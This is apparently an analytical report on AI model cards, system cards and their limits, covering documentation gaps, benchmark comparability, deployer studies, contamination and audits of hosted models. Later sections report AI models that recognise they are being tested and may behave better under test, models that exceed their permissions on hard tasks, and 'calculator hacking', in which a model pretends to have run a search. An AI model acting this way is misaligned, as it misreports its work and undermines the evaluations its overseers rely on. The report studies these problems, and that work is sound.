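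Leon Staufer, the lead author, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the language model underlying their agent. That documentation leaves out the agent's memory, tools and permissions. The gap is most worrying for browser agents, because they work with the least supervision and users have few chances to interrupt them mid-task.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. The index's website lists 227 of 1,350 entries as blank, while the university's announcement gives the number as 198. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, according to the further details in the AI Agent Index. A blank means only that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run the test without publishing the result, but an outsider trying to judge the agent is no better informed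 in that case.

### Late and missing cards

A model card can also come too late to help people decide whether to use a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, when members of the public were already using the model. Google said that the first version was an "experimental" release and that the card would come when the model was generally available.

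OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Two days later, OpenAI released o3 with a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card in the second half of August. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

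Google's and OpenAI's explanations both rely on categories that the companies define themselves. A developer that decides which models count as experimental or frontier also decides when it has to publish a model card. These categories matter little to deployers. A hospital that builds a tool on GPT-4.1 needs to know how often the model gets a drug dose wrong, whether or not a more capable model exists.

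Disclosure looks better in 2026, at least at the largest laboratories. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model went on the European market. Campsie and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card. xAI had already published shorter cards, including one for Grok 4.1, so the improvement was in length.

### Why cards are hard to compare

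A deployer choosing between two well-documented models has to work out whether their cards describe the same thing, and even finding the relevant passage can take time. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they studied. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about its evaluation under 52.

The scores themselves are a bigger problem. Companies that report the same test may differ not only in tools and reasoning time but also in the version or subset of the test they use. Suppose one company gives its model a single attempt at each question, while another gives its model four attempts and counts the question as solved if any of them succeeds. If the second model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its score is

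S = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question per attempt, and one success in four independent attempts counts as solving it, the model scores 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A rival that solves 60% of the questions on its only attempt is twice as good per attempt, but its card shows the lower score. Extra attempts usually raise the score by less than this because real questions vary in difficulty and a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't correct for the effect.

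Campsie and colleagues also point out that many popular tests have become too easy. Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on a test of 500 questions. Assuming the results are independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±2.3 percentage points, so the one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Harder tests make differences between models visible again, but the new scores can't be compared with those of older models, which took the old test.

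Some claims have no common test. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", but readers can compare Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, on tests that OpenAI chose. Results from a test that only one laboratory uses can't help anyone choose between two companies. The test may still be good, since laboratories often invent tests to catch new dangers that existing ones miss.

Transparency scores, like measures of ability, depend on how they are constructed. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search the web for documentation of 50 models and grade how complete it was. They gave almost half of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, and xAI scored around 80%, among the highest of any company. Wan and colleagues gave a third of their points to data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI tied for last with a score of 14. They also assessed an older model and required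 each disclosure to meet a detailed standard. Both results may be valid, but a company could quote whichever it preferred.

### Standard fields and common tests

One remedy is to make every developer answer the same questions. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields, such as intended use, exact test names and known areas of risk. Developers could add these to their existing cards without adopting a new kind of document. The fields would almost completely solve the problem of the 97 section names, and a regulator could search thousands of cards for a missing field.

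Chae and colleagues propose a longer "safety card" for open-weight models. Developers would use it to report the model's lineage, including any other model that generated its training data or graded its answers during training. This would fill a gap, because a model can pick up another's habits of refusing or flattering without sharing any of its weights. The card would also include the model's responses to harmful requests in several forms, such as role-play or gradual escalation over many messages, and instructions for anyone who modifies the model to run the tests again.

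The template gives "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as a sample answer. Two developers could both write this after testing with different requests, one set blatant and the other subtle. Developers are also supposed to report the size of the test set, the date and whether a person or a model judged the answers, but they don't have to use a common set of requests, and numerical benchmarks are optional. A deployer would therefore find the template much more useful for understanding one model than for choosing between two.

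For that, developers would need to use the same tests with the same settings, or publish enough for others to repeat the tests themselves. Wan and colleagues adopted the second standard in 2025, when they began requiring the code and prompts behind an evaluation. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met it for capability evaluations, and only IBM met it for risk evaluations. Developers have a good reason to withhold some prompts, such as those that test whether a model will help with biological weapons, and publishing any test makes it easier to train the next model on the answers. An outside evaluator with a private set of questions could avoid both problems, but every company would have to give it access on the same terms.

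A longer form can also produce more text without more information. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes measurements that make it look safe but have little to do with safety. They reply that model cards have technically skilled readers, unlike the privacy notices that consumers ignore, and that outside audits can check the answers. Their reply depends on those audits, which are still rare for most models.

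### Cards written by language models

The other remedy is to reduce the work. Toma and colleagues built two tools that use a language model. The first, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card into the standard sections. They tested it on their 48 cards by splitting each original into separate facts and checking which ones were lost. The median card lost 4.5% of its facts. About 2% of the sections had something in the wrong place, and 10% needed correction because the tool had added or misread something, often by guessing who the intended users were. The tool is good enough to use if a person checks its output.

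The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from the model's files and any research paper about it. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) entirely correct. The other 22 averaged 1.4 faulty sections each, or about 2% of all sections in the 48 cards. Most of the errors were details that didn't match the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset, and about a quarter were plausible but made up. Toma and colleagues did not check by hand whether each section the jury rejected was wrong, so the error rate is approximate.

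Some errors were already in the developers' own files. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, MCGenie's output listed 80 frequency channels for the audio input, as the research paper does, but the model's configuration file lists 128. Tools like MCGenie could help developers find and fix such contradictions before publishing a model card.

The trial probably overstates how good generated cards would usually be. Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long cards and found that the research paper contributed more than any other input. Many of the models without a card have no paper either, so a tool would have much less to work with. The generated cards were also weakest where deployers most need help. The caveats section was empty in 12 of them and the recommendations section in 11, compared with three of the originals for each section.

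Automation works best for facts that software can record during training. Liang and colleagues found that training tools had apparently generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections, because the tools could estimate emissions themselves. A tool could fill in error rates for older men or Spanish-speaking patients just as easily, but only after somebody had tested the model on those groups.

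## Whether deployers read and use the documents

Software can now draft a model card in minutes, but the card helps only if someone reads it before choosing a model. Researchers have asked people what information they value and what they do in practice, watched them work with documents, and measured whether documents change their choices. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it, but fewer researchers have used it. Asking and watching give weaker evidence because a hospital manager can sincerely say that documentation matters, and even open the card, but still buy the model a colleague recommended.

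### What users say they want

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who had built such models into programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The second group is closest to deployers, although code on GitHub ranges from commercial products to hobby projects.

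Both groups rated ten kinds of information by how much each matters in choosing a model. Among users, 37.5% called documentation critical. Only the model's size scored higher, at 40.3%, while "likes" and other signs of popularity scored 8.3%. These percentages are consistent with 72 of the 95 users answering, so about 27 people called documentation critical. If the other 23 skipped the question because they had no strong view, the share among all users would be 28%.

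Respondents also picked their three biggest worries from a list of eleven. Users most often chose performance that falls short of the developer's claims (42.1%). Incomplete or unclear documentation was chosen by 31.6% of users, compared with 18.0% of publishers. Users who distrust the published scores might study the card more closely, or they might skip it and run their own tests.

Ticking "critical" takes little effort, and few people would tell a researcher that documentation is unimportant. The survey's response rates were also low, at about 7% of the 697 publishers and 5% of the 1,838 users invited. Nearly half of those invited never opened the email, and the rates among those who did were closer to 13% and 10%. Two thirds of the users who replied came from a second round of invitations, sent only to people active in the previous six months.

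People who care about documentation are probably more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it. Suppose that 37.5% of the 5% who replied consider it critical, but only 10% of everyone else does. The true share would then be

0.05 × 37.5% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.4%

which is less than a third of the survey's figure. Ajibode and colleagues reply that their sample isn't just people with grievances, since 36 of the 95 users were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model. That is a fair answer to the worry that only frustrated people replied, but not to the worry that indifferent people threw the email away.

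The survey also covers only models that people download from a public site. A bank that buys access to a closed model may have lawyers and purchasing staff who demand documents privately, and they could read and use them quite differently.

### What they report doing

Fewer people check a model's history than say they want good documentation. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Both groups said that the information was scattered across sites or that the original developer had never documented the base model. Asked how they verify the base model they are working with, they gave these answers:

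| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and cards on the hosting site | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Inspecting the model or its weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Only users of the last method examine the model itself. The others rely on what somebody wrote or on who wrote it, so if a developer names the wrong base model in a card, many users will repeat the mistake. Another 11.6% of users do no checking.

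When the documentation has gaps, users search GitHub, papers and forums, run small experiments, or give up on the model. One wrote that if doubts remain, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". This is the survey's best sign that documentation affects decisions, though it is self-reported. Of the 70 or so users who said how hard it is to choose a model, 40% found it easy and 8.6% found it hard. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the 40% to effective workarounds, but these users may not have needed to know much.

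Some users may miss information that the developer published. For 16 of 20 kinds of information, publishers and users differed significantly on where it belongs. For example, 65.0% of publishers put test results in the README file, while 37.7% of users expect them in the model card. On Hugging Face the README file is the model card, so part of this disagreement must be about names. The disagreement over training settings looks more substantive. Publishers usually describe them in the README (67.5%), while 42.0% of users expect them in a configuration file, which makes it easier to repeat the training.

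Publishers mostly blame gaps in documentation on a lack of time. Only 22.0% said they fully document more than four fifths of their models. Nearly two thirds said deadlines always or often hinder documentation, while 12.8% said the same of worries about competitors. A small publisher's reasons may therefore differ greatly from those of a large laboratory defending copyright cases.

Engineers seem to have long treated model cards as a starting point. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. They typically downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned and tested them, and compared the results. Ten complained of missing details, and nine had found that a model's real performance differed from the developer's claims.

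Almost all of these engineers considered popularity a useful guide, whereas users in the 2026 survey ranked it near the bottom. Habits may have changed, but the questions also differed. Jiang and colleagues asked directly whether popularity helps, while the later survey had people rate it alongside nine other things. The 12 engineers were also unusual because the team approached the people who had uploaded the most models. A small business without a machine learning engineer can't fine-tune three models to see which works.

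There is less evidence about datasheets. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports a study in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. The study found that their own approaches to documenting data were largely ad hoc and short-sighted, even though they both create datasets and use other people's.

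### What researchers saw people do

People can read a model card and still not understand it. Crisan and colleagues showed 20 analysts a standard card for a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. The analysts used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Using the card alone, almost half couldn't correctly explain what the program did. Four took the program for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three who answered correctly were unsure of their answers.

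The analysts then tried an interactive card. It had plainer language and a summary, and it let them type in their own sentences, upload data and see results for particular groups. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But everyone had seen the standard card first, so part of the improvement may have come from spending longer with the same model.

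One analyst said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds". A person can read roughly 130 words of a system card in half a minute. The sections on risk were also hard to use, even in the new format. One analyst asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended, and only four analysts thought the ethically difficult examples would start a discussion.

In a randomised experiment on datasheets, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received a sample of 171 photographs, about 71% of them of men and 89% of people who appeared to be white. Eleven engineers also received a datasheet, which stated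 that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people shown had not necessarily agreed to publication.

The engineers thought aloud as they worked for about 25 minutes. Ten of the 11 who had the datasheet read at least some of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. The difference is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

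The recordings are more persuasive than the totals, because four engineers raised their first ethical concern while reading the datasheet. Another engineer joked through most of it, repeating "do I care?", then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Reading that nobody had was enough to change how the engineer saw the task, prompting the remark "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

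The datasheet could also reassure people too early. One engineer took its existence as a sign that someone had already raised some of the concerns, though the engineer still read it critically. In an ordinary job, the engineers would have had to find the datasheet themselves, under a deadline and without a researcher listening. Boyd also notes that the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing.

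People miss errors in a model card even when they have the program's code in front of them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, gave 16 data scientists a notebook of code and a poor model card to improve, without telling them that the card contradicted the notebook in three places. Half of them used DocML, a tool that shows the standard card sections beside the code and links each section to the relevant lines. The eight people without the tool fixed 10 of 24 errors (three per person), and the eight with it fixed 9.

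DocML seemed to broaden what people wrote. Three of the eight people who had it added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. However, a technical fault kept one of those three from using DocML until the end of the last task, so the tool probably doesn't explain that person's addition. Bhat and colleagues studied people who write cards, but their result on errors is a concern for deployers, who usually don't have the developer's notebook to check the card against.

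### Whether a card changes the choice

In November 2022 Liang and colleagues tried to measure how model cards affect people's actual choice of models. They selected 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had either no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes and 600 words on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week and 16 in the next. For comparison, it picked 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged.

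Downloads rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cards, such as holidays or a burst of interest in AI. To remove these shared changes, the team used a method called difference-in-differences. It compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and then compared the two groups:

Effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without)

In the first batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

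Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a comparison group should cancel out a holiday that affects everybody. The small number of models is a more likely reason for the conflicting results. An average rise of 29% across 16 models could mean that every model gained 29%, or that one gained 464% and the other 15 gained nothing. A single model can gain sharply because a popular program starts using it.

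Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that anyone had read the cards. Longer cards give search engines more text to match, so more people may find the model. A card may also contain code for loading the model, which a visitor can copy without reading about its limitations. One person may download a model many times, and automated systems may download a copy whenever they start. People also download models that have no card. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a language model called SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no card.

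Downloads can also be a misleading measure of a model card's success, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, a clinic might read that a model performs badly on Spanish text and choose another. A better experiment would add a clear warning to some cards at random, then check whether the users it applies to choose a different model while other users' choices stay the same.

### The case against disclosure

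In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. The book covers loan papers, medical consent forms and website terms. For such a law to work, legislators must ask for the right information, companies must present it well, and the public must read it, understand it and act on it. Each new notice also competes with all the others for attention.

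The losses multiply at each step. If 30% of deployers open a card, half of those understand the part that matters to them, and half of those act on it, the card changes the decisions of

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

of deployers. These figures are invented, but the studies give no reason to expect much better. One common reply is that people who read model cards are professionals, unlike the shopper who clicks "I agree". The analysts in the interactive card study were professionals too, and many of them couldn't tell what the model was for.

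A stronger reply is that most people don't need to read a disclosure themselves. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when the information becomes part of how people already make decisions and companies change what they do in response. Los Angeles County, for example, has restaurants post a hygiene grade where customers can see it, so diners can use an inspector's work without reading the report. Similarly, few investors study company accounts closely, but analysts do, and their advice reaches people who have never opened an annual report.

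Intermediaries of this kind already exist for AI. The analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study were potential intermediaries, since 18 of the 20 said without prompting that the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One engineer who reads a card carefully may choose the model for a product that thousands of people use. But even an expert can't reliably rank two models whose developers tested them with different settings.

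A US federal rule on health software shows how hard it is to judge a disclosure requirement by how many people read the disclosures. The rule, published in 2024, required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. It listed 31 items, including the tool's purpose, unsuitable uses, training data and fairness checks. The requirement applied from the start of 2025, and that December the health department proposed dropping it as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

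To judge the rule, the department would need to know who read the information and whether they did so before the tool was chosen. A low number of readers would not be enough reason to drop the rule. In one hospital, a committee of 10 might read the information and reject a poor tool on behalf of 5,000 clinicians, protecting all its patients from that tool. In another, hundreds of clinicians might open the page only after the purchase, when they can no longer choose a different tool.

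### A card that deployers can act on

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The classifier estimates whether a new image, with no fingerprint on file, might also show abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains how online platforms and investigators can use the model card. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal, co-wrote the article.

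The platform has to decide how high an image's score must be before the system flags it. The card describes in detail the trade-off between recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse. Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, of which 100 show abuse. The classifier might flag 80 of those and 400 harmless images with a strict threshold, or 95 and 4,000 with a looser one.

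If one reviewer can check 500 images a day, the strict threshold requires one reviewer and the looser threshold requires nine. The platform can then decide whether finding another 15 abuse images a day is worth paying eight more reviewers and exposing them to distressing material.

The card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues had urged in 2018. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold or send more borderline images to human reviewers.

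Few platforms could have found this gap themselves. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a platform generally can't collect its own test set. OpenAI could test the classifier because it worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that gave it controlled access to data from past cases. The rates may differ on another platform's images, but without them most deployers could only guess at the classifier's performance.

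Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in the month of the release, too early to show whether any platform had changed its threshold. They also point out that the makers of competing classifiers publish no model cards. A platform troubled by the 61.3% could switch to one of those products, but it would have no way to check whether the replacement misses more.

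## Where documented and actual behaviour differ

Even deployers who read the documents may find that a model behaves differently in use, as did nine of the 12 engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed. This difference has four main causes. The developer's tests may have predicted real use poorly, or the developer may have tested one model and released another. Someone may have changed the model after the developer wrote the card, or the deployer may have changed it. Identifying the cause matters because better tests won't correct a card that describes an earlier version of the model.

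### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are public, so a model trained on public text may have seen the questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The model's score then partly measures memory and overstates how well it will handle a deployer's new questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, was a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini produced the correct code change, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

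OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

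*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much contamination can add to a score. It examined four base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, none of which were in its input. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original.

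The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. Two of the others each lost less than two points. The lower figure isn't an accurate measure of ERNIE's ability either, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The method also misses questions that a model learned in paraphrased form.

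Outsiders can look for contamination by rewriting test questions. On 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with that on new versions that require the same reasoning and answer. If the two match, the model probably didn't benefit from memorising the wording, but it may still have learned the answer.

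When test questions may have appeared in the training data, the best remedy is for an outside evaluator to test the model on new, private questions. For public benchmarks, the developer can search its training data for the questions and publish what it finds. Outsiders can't run this search for most closed models.

### Prompts unlike real use

Many safety tests use prompts chosen because they were likely to make a model misbehave. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into them.

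Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested an alternative at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in the new answers. After the new model's release, the team applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the two rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

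When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's system cards also include results from difficult prompts, but only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that kind of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts only 54%, about the same as chance. The 54% is imprecise because the comparison covers a few dozen cases at most, but it suggests that results from difficult prompts are unreliable for judging whether a new model will misbehave less often than the last one.

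The simulation made some large errors too. It tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

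Williams and colleagues suggest publishing such forecasts in system cards, along with the rates later observed. Readers could then see how far to trust the next forecast. Outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, so they can make only rougher forecasts. The team's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

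### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 which of a set of conversation records were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test records as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions made most of the tests easy to recognise.

When GPT-5.2 took tests of whether it behaves as intended, its written reasoning dealt with grading or oversight in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one, but if it behaves better when it recognises a test, its model card will make it look safer than it is.

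The problem may be growing. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model states significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model made such statements so often that the evaluator's tests were unreliable.

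Training can also make good test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained models not to act covertly. Afterwards, the models acted covertly less often in tests, but they had also become more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

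The same doubt applies to a prominent claim about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. A critic replied in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the situation was contrived, and that in at least half of the cases Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded. This makes the 0% weaker evidence of how Astra behaves outside a test, though it doesn't show that Astra would misbehave there. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

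A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users make the same odd request that made the model suspicious, it will probably be just as suspicious in real use, so the test is still a fair guide. An unrealistic environment is a bigger problem because users never encounter it. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations, and they should report how often the model recognised each test alongside that test's result.

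### What zero failures can show

Even a realistic test that no model recognises can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer tests a model in 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

At 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations without a failure.

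The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use. If the developer wrote them all in English, the bound doesn't apply to requests in Spanish.

Simulated deployment helps, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that it can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 50 times a day. Targeted tests can reveal rarer failures, but they can't show how often users will encounter them.

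This part of the gap will remain however carefully a developer writes the card. The card can at least give the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate instead of only "0%". After release, the developer and deployers have to look for other failures in real use.

### A released model that nobody tested

Sometimes the test result is accurate but belongs to a different model from the one released. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). LMArena is a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

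LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied training on test sets and blamed uneven quality elsewhere on services that had not yet set the model up properly.

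The fall of 30 places looks worse than it was, because the differences in score between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder. But when Meta compared Maverick's cost and performance with its rivals', it used the score of a different model from the one deployers could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had also tested privately on LMArena in the run-up to the release. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose all 27 have a true score of 1,400 and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then average about 1,420.

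Safety test results can also describe an earlier configuration than the one released. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI tested its safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards to fix a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but readers could not check this.

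Developers can fix this by giving an exact version identifier for every result and repeating the important tests on the version they release. They must also name the tested version in a way that shows how it differs from the released one. Meta called its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was accurate, but voters couldn't tell from the name that Meta had customised the model to please them. Developers would also have to give outside evaluators enough time before launch to test the safeguards in their final configuration.

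### Checking what a host serves

Many deployers use open-weight models through a cloud host. The host can save money by quantising the model or sending some requests to a smaller one. The developer's model card may then not match the model that processes the deployer's requests. Signed weights don't prevent this, because the deployer can't check the signature without access to the files.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from the answers alone. The auditor runs the published weights to collect reference answers, sends the same prompts to the host, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Looking for identical answers is not much use, because a model chooses its words partly at random and rarely writes the same long answer twice. The test instead counts the positions at which two answers match, and calculates

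D = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

where S is the average number of matches between two answers from the sets named.

Suppose the prompt is a question about a shop's opening hours. The reference answers are "open at nine" and "open at ten", which match in two positions. The host's answers are "closed on Sunday" and "closed on Monday", which also match in two. No reference answer matches a host answer in any position, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0 = 4. If answers from different sets also matched in two positions on average, D would be 0.

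The auditor can check whether a large D could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating D each time. If the recalculated D is almost never as large as the original, the host is probably serving something different. Four answers are too few for this, so Gao and colleagues collected an average of 10 per prompt for 20 to 25 prompts. In trials on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantising them, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time.

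"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 services, run by nine companies, that each offered one of four Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both of the usual levels of precision. The answers from one company's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the published model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a small deployer could afford one.

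Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies audited, and all its services passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.

The test shows that a service's answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. On programming problems, larger differences in the answers correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39). *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also choose their own settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Gao and colleagues asked every host for the same amount of randomness, but a hidden system prompt could still explain some of the 11 failures.

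Later audits have concentrated on hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries an auditor needs as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests the host diverts, q is the chance that an answer from the substitute gives it away, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution. If q is 20% and δ is 5%, the auditor needs 15 queries to catch a host that diverts every request, but 300 to catch one that diverts 5%. The real model will sometimes give a suspicious answer too, so a careful auditor needs more than this.

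A determined host may still escape detection. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models from the same family can differ only subtly, and that a host can disguise the differences by editing the answers or adding instructions. Hosts that want to prove their honesty have stronger options. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor repeats the calculation with the same random seed as the host, which leaves the host far less room to produce different text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) checks the host's computation without revealing the model's weights, but assumes that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests.

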